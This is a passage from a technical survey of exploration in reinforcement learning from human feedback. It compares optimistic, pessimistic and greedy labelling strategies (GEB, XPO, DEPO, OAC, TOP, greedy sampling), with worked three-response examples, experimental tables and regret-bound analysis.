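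They propose a different test for optimism, which is whether a bonus raises a response's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies gave that response. The reference policy stands in for those earlier policies. Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) passes this test by replacing $u$ in the formula above with a function that decreases as the policy's probability $\pi$ rises. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus is the average of that function over the reference policy's responses. Choosing $1-\log\pi$ recovers XPO's term. The new versions use $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ or $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, up to constants.

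All of these versions lower the probability of responses that the reference policy gives often. The pressure is constant for $-\pi$, while for $1/\pi$ it is much stronger on responses that are already unlikely. Their scales also differ, so developers have to tune the bonus's coefficient separately for each version. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the ordinary loss.

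Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and to measure how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out prompts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs with the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
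|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% ± 1.3 | 72.9% ± 0.9 |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 80.6% ± 1.0 | 73.9% ± 1.1 |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 79.7% ± 1.1 | 74.4% ± 0.9 |
| GEB with arctanh | 79.6% ± 1.0 | 74.6% ± 1.0 |

Across three kinds of penalty, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests. The advantage over earlier bonuses is less clear. In single runs, XPO reached 79.7% with Mistral and 72.4% with Llama. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, the three versions of GEB scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9, and DPO scored 25.7. As the theory predicts, the uncorrected bonus did worse than no bonus in three of four tests with the Hellinger and forward KL penalties.

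It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from exploration. In practice the bonus applies only to rejected responses, which worked better than applying it to all responses. It therefore partly strengthens what DPO already does to rejected responses. The variety of word sequences in sampled responses hardly changed, although GEB sampled more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

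A mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence because it was designed to make good responses rare. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, could solve within two attempts. They trained the model on the remaining 12,000, scoring its answers with a checking program instead of a reward model. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct.

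| Benchmark | DPO | GEB, range over three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

### Choosing the opponent

Some optimistic algorithms waste comparisons, as Li and Yan found, because they choose the second response poorly. Their first counterexample concerns VPO, which takes both responses from the current policy. Of the three possible responses, $a_0$ has a reward of 1 and the other two have rewards of 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly gives $a_0$.

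With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include $a_0$. The data then don't show how the other two responses compare with it, so the optimistic reward function gives at least one of them the maximum reward and $a_0$ the minimum. The new policy almost never chooses $a_0$, so later comparisons are almost always between the other two responses and cannot correct the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing half a point or more per round for 11,000 rounds.

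XPO and SELM avoid this by taking the second response from the reference policy, but that response may be too weak to give a useful comparison. In the second counterexample, the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Either rare response beats the common one more than 99.9% of the time, so thousands of comparisons with the common response may not show which rare one is better. Comparing the two rare responses directly would favour the better one 88% of the time.

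Suppose each rare response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and $\beta = 0.1$. As long as the policy's responses win every comparison, the policy divides its choices equally between them and loses 0.93 per use. The chance that they win every comparison for 1,000 rounds is about two in three. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, or about 500 million when the largest reward is 10.

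Li and Yan address this problem by comparing the current policy's response with one from the previous round's policy, and by measuring their optimistic estimate of improvement relative to the latest policy. The opponent then improves along with the policy, and the comparisons provide information about the same reward differences that the algorithm estimates optimistically. They prove a bound on total regret that grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $T^{0.52}$ for $\beta = 0.1$. This is slightly faster than the $\sqrt T$ of earlier bounds, but the other factors are no longer exponential in the size of the rewards or in $1/\beta$. The proof covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the paper reports no experiments.

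A test by Zhang supports part of the argument. Zhang trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an optimistic method for three rounds. The average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and -2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%. So a weak opponent did some harm, but the failure in the first counterexample did not occur.

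### Calculating the bonus from past comparisons

XPO and GEB treat a response as worth exploring if the reference policy rarely gives it. A rare response may already have many labels, though, and neither bonus takes account of them directly. Zhang's method, DEPO, calculates the uncertainty from the comparisons themselves:

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

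where $\psi$ is the difference between two responses' features. This is the width from pessimistic maximum likelihood, now added instead of subtracted. The features are the reference model's internal activations, averaged over each response and compressed to 512 numbers.

DEPO adds $b$ to the implied reward gap between the two responses, converts the sum to a win probability, and rewards the policy when that probability is high. The table compares DEPO with three other methods after three rounds. POPO, by Chen and colleagues, uses a similar bonus without the uncertainty term. For the first two columns, an 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons for a Llama 3 model of the same size. The same reward model judged responses to the held-out prompts, while AlpacaEval 2 used a different judge. For the code columns, the model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the labels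 came from running each program on test cases.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space somewhat more evenly than those of the other methods. But the uncertainty term may not be responsible for these gains. In the theoretical version, the policy can earn a larger bonus by writing unfamiliar responses. To save time, the practical version applies the bonus only to responses already sampled, where $b$ is fixed, so it can only change how strongly training adjusts each response's probability. Zhang scales the typical value of $b$ to 0.02 in every round, which changes that strength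 by at most 2%.

The theoretical advantage is doubtful too. Zhang derives a bound with a term proportional to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma_0}$ and presents it as an improvement on the worst-case $d\sqrt T$. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma_0$ measures how evenly the comparisons cover all directions. Since the feature differences have length at most 1 in this analysis, $\gamma_0$ cannot exceed $1/d$, so the new term is always at least $d\sqrt T$.

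## Pessimistic policies over repeated labelling rounds

The exploration bonuses above make a policy optimistic while people are still labelling its responses. A developer could instead keep the policy pessimistic in every round and rely on new labels to remove the uncertainty. This works only if the policy produces the responses that lack labels, and a pessimistic policy tends to avoid them.

### Fifty more labels for three responses

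In the three-response example, A has 100 labels, B has 4 and C has 1, and B is the best. Suppose each new label goes to whichever response the current rule selects. For simplicity, assume every new label equals the response's true reward and the standard error is still $0.5/\sqrt n$.

With $k = 2$, the pessimistic rule always selects A, so B gets no new labels and its lower bound stays at 0.30. A's lower bound rises from 0.50 to 0.52 after 50 labels and can never pass 0.60. Labelling A also makes B harder to select. At the start, B's lower bound exceeds A's for any $k$ below 1, but this threshold falls towards 0.8 as A gets more labels.

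The optimistic rule starts with C, whose upper bound is 1.90. One new label lowers C's estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 and its upper bound to 1.21, so the rule selects B next, whose upper bound is 1.30. After ten new labels, eight of them for B, B's lower bound is 0.51, now above A's. Once B has 50 labels, its lower bound is 0.66. A developer who collects labels optimistically and then selects a response pessimistically therefore chooses B.

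Greedy collection does even better here. It labels C once, which lowers C's estimate to 0.5, and then selects B every time. But this depends on B's estimate being right. If B's first four labels had averaged 0.5 instead of 0.8, the greedy rule would select A, whose estimate is 0.6, after one label for C and never return to B. B's first four labels would average less than 0.6 about 21% of the time. Greedy collection thus corrects overestimates but not underestimates, because it doesn't collect new labels for an underestimated response.

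The table shows where 50 new labels go and how much reward each rule loses on the way, compared with always using B.

| Rule | New labels for A, B, C | Reward lost | New labels if B starts at 0.5 | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 50, 0, 0 | 10.0 | 50, 0, 0 | 10.0 |
| Greedy | 0, 49, 1 | 0.7 | 49, 0, 1 | 10.5 |
| Optimistic | 0, 47, 3 | 2.1 | 0, 47, 3 | 2.1 |

The pessimistic rule has the greedy rule's weakness to a greater degree, because its penalty can keep it from choosing B even when B's estimate is correct. With noisy labels, an optimistic rule with a fixed $k$ can also have this weakness, since a run of low labels could push B's upper bound below A's. UCB1 avoids this by slowly raising an option's bonus while it goes unchosen.

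A KL penalty can reduce the problem by making the policy less deterministic. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on the lower bounds still chooses B 12% of the time. If the developer retrains it after every label, B's lower bound passes A's after about 30 labels on average. With $\beta = 0.02$, however, the policy has only about a 1% chance of producing B even once in the next 10,000 labels.

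### What one comparison can teach

Comparisons make the problem worse because, as with online DPO, comparing A with itself teaches the predictor nothing.

Suppose the reward depends on a single feature with an unknown weight $\theta$, and the two responses differ by $z$ in that feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\theta z)$. The information that one comparison provides about $\theta$ is

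$$p(1-p)\,z^2,$$

and after $n$ such comparisons the standard error of the weight is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)z^2}$. The table gives some values for a true weight of 1.

| Difference in the feature | Chance that people prefer the better response | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
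| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

Comparing near-identical responses gives little information because $z^2$ is tiny, even though the responses are evenly matched. Comparing very different responses is also uninformative, as in Li and Yan's example of a weak opponent. The most informative comparisons are in between, with a reward gap of about 2.4 points.

When responses vary in several features, comparing two responses gives information only about the direction in which they differ. Suppose the first batch of labelled responses contains no worked examples, so the predictor's estimate of how much people like them is uncertain. A pessimistic policy leaves worked examples out, so both responses in every new pair lack them. Further labelling rounds therefore change neither the uncertainty about worked examples nor the penalty that keeps the policy from writing any.

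### Four rounds of labelling with a language model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied overoptimization over four labelling rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new predictor from the same starting checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the predictors had 70 million. Nearly all the results average eight random seeds.

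After the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies trained from the supervised fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward at that divergence. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained under every method after the fourth.

Performance depended heavily on which old labels the predictor was trained on. Wolf and colleagues trained it on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled evenly from all rounds, or on all the comparisons so far. Training on all of them worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This takes more computing time but no extra human work, because people label the same comparisons under all three methods.

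By the fourth round, pooling gives the predictor four times as many comparisons as the other two methods, which probably explains much of pooling's advantage. But the source of the responses also matters, since a predictor trained only on the fourth round's 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse that happened with the first round's 1,000.

Wolf and colleagues also tested worst-case aggregation, taking the lowest score among the predictors from successive rounds. Coste and colleagues had instead used predictors trained on the same labels with different seeds. With 70-million-parameter predictors, worst-case aggregation did not match pooling. With 160 million parameters, it improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Taking the mean improved similarly, so the gain may come from combining larger predictors rather than from pessimism.

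This version of worst-case aggregation cannot correct an early score that was too low. If the first round's predictor gives a good response a score of 0.3, the lowest score can never rise above 0.3, however many favourable labels the response receives later, because that predictor never changes. Retraining a single predictor on the pooled labels can raise the score.

Wolf and colleagues tracked gold reward, KL divergence and how closely the distribution of predicted rewards matched that of gold rewards. They did not measure how varied the responses sent for labelling were, or check a pessimistic policy's comparisons against an exploring policy's, so the experiment doesn't show whether pessimism keeps useful data from being collected. The results with larger predictors suggest that ensembles can still help when labelling continues, which Coste and colleagues had left open, but they don't show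 which good responses a pessimistic policy never tried.

The experiment gives indirect evidence that it is risky for a policy to lose variety. Starting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy had concentrated its probability on too few outputs to change much. Averaging the previous policy's weights with those it had started from gave steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs.

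Wolf and colleagues also relate repeated rounds to the theory of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data that it later learns from. A reward predictor is stable if retraining it on the responses of its own optimized policy produces the same predictor. The usual proof of convergence does not apply to RLHF, because a small change in the predictor can change the optimized policy a lot. Even a stable predictor may not lead to a good policy. In the three-response example, pessimistic collection soon settles on A.

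### Pessimistic underexploration in robot control

The closest direct evidence comes from simulated robots. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) examined algorithms that train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The robot observes true rewards at every step, so the uncertainty is about the later consequences of its actions, not about what people want.

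Two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, train two critics and use the lower estimate. For estimates $q_1$ and $q_2$,

$$\min(q_1,q_2) = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2} - \frac{|q_1-q_2|}{2}.$$

The second term is the two estimates' standard deviation, so taking the lower estimate gives a lower confidence bound with $k = 1$.

The policy moves toward the actions where this bound is highest and tries a narrower range of actions. If the peak is an error, the robot has to try actions further away to discover this, which a narrow policy rarely does. Ciosek and colleagues call this problem pessimistic underexploration.

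To show that the problem occurs in practice, they plotted SAC's lower bound and its policy in six randomly chosen states while it trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In one state, the policy had concentrated tightly around a peak in the lower bound. The plot doesn't show the actions' true values, so it can't confirm that the peak was an error, and six states are too few to estimate how often this happens.

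Their remedy, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), gives better evidence. It keeps the lower bound for training the critics and the main policy, but a second policy chooses the actions that the robot tries. This second policy maximizes

$$\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} + k\,\frac{|q_1-q_2|}{2}$$

while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the main policy. Using a linear approximation, OAC simply shifts the main policy's average action in the direction in which the upper bound rises fastest. The upper bound affects training only through the experience that the robot collects.

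On Humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). SAC doesn't shift its actions, so this comparison alone cannot show that optimism caused the difference. Ciosek and colleagues therefore tested a version of OAC that shifts its actions to increase the lower bound rather than the upper bound. The optimistic version did better on Humanoid, but only slightly better or no different on the other four tasks. Pessimistic exploration can therefore slow learning, though it often does little harm.

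Tuning on four tasks gave $k = 4.66$ for exploration and a penalty of 3.65 standard deviations for training the main policy, compared with a penalty of one in the standard algorithms. Perhaps the main policy can be more pessimistic when it no longer has to collect its own data. This explanation is tentative because the search used one seed per setting and did not allow a penalty below one standard deviation.

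### Changing the degree of pessimism during training

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a single policy but varied its degree of pessimism. At the start of each episode, their method, TOP, chooses between the mean of two critics' estimates and a lower bound somewhat below the lower of the two. A bandit algorithm makes this choice, favouring the option that has recently raised the robot's total reward. Moskovitz and colleagues count the mean as optimistic because a policy that maximizes it tends to choose overestimated actions.

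The optimistic setting scored higher on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the pessimistic one on Hopper. TOP matched the better setting on both. The next table shows average scores over ten runs. TOP also predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just its mean, so the middle column shows TD3 with only that feature added.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with reward distributions | TOP |
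|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,336 |

The best degree of pessimism also changed during training, and the change differed by environment. TOP became more optimistic over time on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, it became more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then more optimistic.

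TOP would be hard to use in RLHF because it depends on observing the true reward of every episode. If the predicted reward were used instead, the bandit would favour whichever setting best exploits the predictor's errors. Asking people to judge the policy under each setting would avoid this but would require many labels.

A developer might prefer to be pessimistic at first and explore later, once the policy is reasonably good. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this on a bandit with ten options and 1,000 initial observations. Over the next 100,000 trials, the confidence coefficient moves from a pessimistic value to an optimistic one. Regret jumps when the coefficient changes and ends up large, whether the change is gradual or abrupt. The three-response example shows why waiting may not help. After 50 labels for A, the upper bound of C is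 still 1.90, so an optimistic rule still has to try C first, as it would have at the beginning.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reverses the order. It makes the policy's objective more optimistic at the start of training and then gradually removes the adjustment, which it calls pessimism annealing. Early exploration then informs the rest of training, and the final objective has no bonus. RUNE's shrinking bonus works similarly.

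### One policy to use and another to explore

OAC separates the policy that collects data from the policy that the developer wants to use. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to comparisons. In each round, a greedy main policy $\pi_1$ maximizes the predicted reward with the usual KL penalty. A second policy $\pi_2$, which they call the enhancer, explores behaviour whose reward relative to the main policy is most uncertain. People then compare one response from each policy.

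Let $\Gamma(\pi,\pi_1)$ be an upper limit on the error in the predicted reward difference between a policy $\pi$ and the main policy. The exploring policy maximizes $\Gamma(\pi,\pi_1)$ among the policies that satisfy

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) \;\le\; \Gamma(\pi,\pi_1).$$

The left side measures how far the exploring policy moves from the main one, and the right side measures how much it could learn there. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an uncertainty of 0.5, the exploring policy can always choose a response that has a probability of 0.7% under the main policy. When the uncertainty falls to 0.1, that probability must be at least 37%, so exploration shrinks as labels accumulate.

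A short argument shows that this constraint never excludes the best policy $\pi^*$. Let $\hat J$ be the KL-penalized objective with predicted rewards and $J$ the same objective with true rewards. The algebra behind the KL-regularized solution gives

$$\hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi^*) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_1).$$

The main policy's true objective is no higher than that of $\pi^*$, so its predicted lead over $\pi^*$ comes entirely from errors in the predictor. Those errors are at most $\Gamma(\pi^*,\pi_1)$, so $\pi^*$ satisfies the constraint.

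The true lead of $\pi^*$ over the main policy must also come from such errors, because the main policy has the higher predicted objective. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_1) \;\le\; \Gamma(\pi^*,\pi_1) \;\le\; \Gamma(\pi_2,\pi_1).$$

The last step holds because $\pi_2$ has the largest uncertainty of all the policies that satisfy the constraint. Having people compare responses from $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ reduces the uncertainty that limits how much worse the main policy can be, so the main policy needs no bonus of its own.

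*RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains the need for a second policy in similar terms. A main policy that only exploits past data works if new data keep adding information or if the original data already cover enough behaviour, which the paper considers unlikely in practice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) extends the two-policy design to preferences that a single score cannot represent.

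Searching every possible language-model policy for the one with the most uncertain reward is infeasible, so practical methods must approximate $\pi_2$. Asghari and colleagues, for example, sample many responses from the main policy and label the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most. This takes much less compute than training a second model, but it cannot find responses that the main policy never generates.

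Because the exploring policy supplies the missing labels, the developer can also give users a more cautious policy than $\pi_1$. In the three-response example, users would then never see C.

### When exploration is unsafe or labels are expensive

A developer can keep exploration away from users when paid raters can judge a response before anyone relies on it. A bad summary then uses up one of the developer's labels. If the labels come from users' own choices, each trial of C gives a user 0.7 less reward. If the system controls a robot or sends messages, an exploratory action can do harm before anyone labels it.

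OAC limits the KL divergence between its exploring policy and its main one partly for safety. Ciosek and colleagues say that staying close to the main policy makes catastrophic actions less likely. But a small KL divergence does not make an action safe, because a dangerous action may be only slightly less probable than a safe one. A developer can explore in a simulator or rule out some actions altogether. Uncertainty about the excluded actions then remains, so the policy should stay pessimistic about them.

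Whether more labelling is worthwhile also depends on what labels cost. Suppose each label costs as much as one point of reward is worth, and the alternative is to stop labelling and use A. Each use of B gains 0.2 over A, so the ten labels that establish B's advantage recover their cost after 50 uses. If B's true reward were only 0.62, raising its lower bound to A's true reward of 0.60 would take about 2,500 labels. Each use would then gain 0.02, so recovering the cost would take about 125,000 uses. For small improvements on rare requests, a developer may do better to keep the cautious choice and use the labels elsewhere.

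## Greedy sampling with neither penalty nor bonus

In the three-response example, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ kept even the pessimistic policy choosing B 12% of the time, so B still got some labels. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this effect to prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy trained on the unadjusted predicted reward can collect varied enough data without an exploration bonus. However, the paper's guarantees weaken exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, and developers usually choose a small $\beta$.

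### The algorithm

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a new prompt, and the reference policy writes another.
2. A person chooses the better response.
3. The developer refits the reward predictor to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. The next policy is the KL-regularized optimum for the new predictor, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$.

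Greedy sampling is XPO without the optimistic term. It is greedy only in that it uses the reward estimate without adjusting it. The resulting policy still samples among responses instead of always giving the highest-scoring one.

A version for general preferences fits a preference model instead. The next policy is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for people's preference, each subject to a KL penalty.

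### Why no response disappears

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ then lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. So does $Z$, which is the average of that factor over the reference policy's responses. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, however badly the predictor underrates it. An underrated response therefore keeps appearing, and new labels correct its score. The reference policy also supplies half of the responses directly. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for a given estimate always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, so a greedy rule can stop choosing B after a few unlucky labels.

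### Why regret grows so slowly

The KL penalty also makes small errors cheap. By the same algebra that gives the regularized optimum $\pi^*$, a policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of it by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. When the predicted rewards have small errors $e$, this shortfall is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(e)}{2\beta},$$

which depends on the square of the errors. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. A predictor that estimates the gap as 0.6 costs 0.019 per use, and one that estimates it as 0.4 costs 0.005. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

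If the squared error after $t$ rounds is proportional to $1/t$, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, or about $\log T$. UCB1 also has logarithmic regret, but its bound depends on the gaps between the options and becomes useless when the gaps are tiny. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case regret over all gaps grows as $\sqrt T$. The new bound needs no assumption about the gaps.

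For Bradley-Terry preferences, the theorem states that regret is at most a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how long new comparisons can keep exposing differences between reward functions that agreed on the earlier ones. The bound for general preferences has the same form.

With a fixed set of labels, the greedy policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the regularized optimum if the number of comparisons is at least

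$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of comparisons needed, whereas the usual rate without a KL penalty would quadruple it. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage, and the paper calls its condition single-policy coverage. But the single policy is the *reference* policy, so the data must include every response that policy could give. Pessimistic methods need data that cover only a good policy and, when learning from comparisons, a baseline.

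### Simulations with a strong penalty

The paper's simulations use six possible responses and linear models with five-dimensional features, with $\beta = 1$ in the main comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimistic alternative adds an uncertainty bonus with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. An optimistic policy is too difficult to compute for general preferences, so the alternative draws several candidates, runs a small tournament among them, and uses the winner as the second response.

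Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as the optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret. It also converged with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 0.33. These values favour greedy sampling, because even at 0.33 a response keeps at least 5% of its reference probability. The experiments therefore don't test the small values of $\beta$ at which a policy could go a long time without sampling a response.

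### The exponential factor

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at 0.1 and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at 0.01. The proofs contain larger factors, about $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ for Bradley-Terry preferences and $e^{9/\beta}/\beta^3$ for general ones. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the offline formula requires about 120,000 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and 78 trillion at $\beta = 0.1$.

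The paper leaves open whether this dependence on $\beta$ is fundamental. A small example shows that the online algorithm cannot avoid an exponential factor in the worst case. Suppose one rare response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The developer considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that gives every response 0. Until the rare response appears in a comparison, both functions fit the data equally well. If maximum likelihood picks the wrong one, the greedy policy is identical to the reference policy, so it rarely samples the rare response.

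| β | Reference probability of the good response | Its probability under the regularized optimum | Loss per round until it appears | Average wait in rounds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.27% | 0.0007 | 500 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 96% | 0.31 | 500 | 160 |
| 0.02 | one in a billion | nearly 100% | 0.59 | 500 million | 290 million |

Missing the response causes almost no loss when the penalty is strong, because even the optimal policy rarely gives it. When the penalty is weak, the optimal policy relies on the response, but the reference policy almost never gives it. If the response's reference probability is close to $e^{-1/\beta}$, the wait for it grows as $e^{1/\beta}$, while the loss per round shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$. An optimistic algorithm would choose the more favourable reward function and try the rare response almost immediately.

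The greedy theorems are therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can lose reward for exponentially many rounds, because the upper bound allows for that many. They also don't contradict the failure of greedy selection on a fixed set of comparisons, since that example has no KL penalty and $C$ is infinite because one of the responses never appears in the data. Huang and colleagues' case for the chi-squared penalty concerns true reward rather than the KL-penalized objective.

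### What zero regret means

That difference between objectives matters even in the three-response example. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for the regularized objective produces A 35% of the time, B 43% and C 21%. Its regret is zero by definition, but its average true reward is 0.58, less than the 0.60 from always choosing A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces B 88% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.78.

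In general, let $a^*$ be the best response. A policy that always gives it has a penalized reward of $r(a^*) - \beta\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*))$. The regularized optimum does at least as well, and its own KL penalty cannot be negative, so

$$r(a^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\le\; \beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

If the best response has a reference probability of 1%, guaranteeing a true reward within 0.05 of the best requires $\beta$ to be about 0.011, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to $10^{40}$. This theory can give the developer a regularized target close to the highest true reward or a useful greedy guarantee, but not both.

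The regularized objective is a reasonable measure of success if the developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, perhaps to keep responses varied. If the KL penalty is there only to guard against errors in the predictor, true reward is the better measure.

### Attempts to improve the bound

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. Their argument is simplest when labellers give numerical scores. They first show that the predictor's squared errors under all past policies add up to a limited total, which grows only logarithmically with $N$ and $T$. Any two policies that the algorithm could produce have probabilities within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other. The error under a new policy is therefore at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the average error under past policies, and that average falls as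 $1/t$. The resulting regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The same result holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons. For general preferences, keeping the eluder dimension reduces the earlier factor of $e^{9/\beta}/\beta^3$ to $e^{1/\beta}/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls from about $10^{42}$ to about 220,000.

Their bounds for optimistic algorithms have no exponential factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most the smaller of $d/\beta$ and $\sqrt{dT}$. With numerical scores, the greedy bound is better roughly when the eluder dimension $d$ exceeds $e^{2/\beta}\log T$. Over 5,000 rounds, this threshold is about 63 at $\beta = 1$ and about four billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

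Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, using numerical scores. They varied the penalty strength $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005 and averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, while the optimistic algorithm had lower regret when the penalty was very weak. In the earlier simulations at $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling had done slightly worse than optimism, so the ranking under a strong penalty depends on the problem and probably on the size of the bonus, since a large bonus can waste trials if the policy is already varied.

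Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, eliminate the exponential factor by assuming better exploration. The current greedy policy still writes one response, but a separate exploration policy writes the other. That policy's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. Leaving out constants, regret is at most

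$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{d^2\sqrt T\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}},$$

whichever is smaller. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $C_{\min}$ measures how much the exploration policy's responses vary in the direction where they vary least. The second expression does not contain $\beta$, so the guarantee survives when the penalty becomes very weak.

However, the result depends strongly on the number of features, $d$. Since $C_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/d$ in their setting, the factor $d^4/C_{\min}$ is at least $10^{10}$ for 100 features. The assumption also excludes the difficult case in the table above, where neither source of responses is likely to produce the good response. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can approximate such an exploration policy by sampling from several language models or at different temperatures. This may be practical,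 but the greedy policy then no longer has to do all the exploring.

The proof requires only a strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose upward curvature stays above some positive minimum as the policy moves. This curvature is enough to make the loss depend on the squared error, so the proof doesn't use the exponential formula for the KL-regularized optimum.

### Sampling under other penalties

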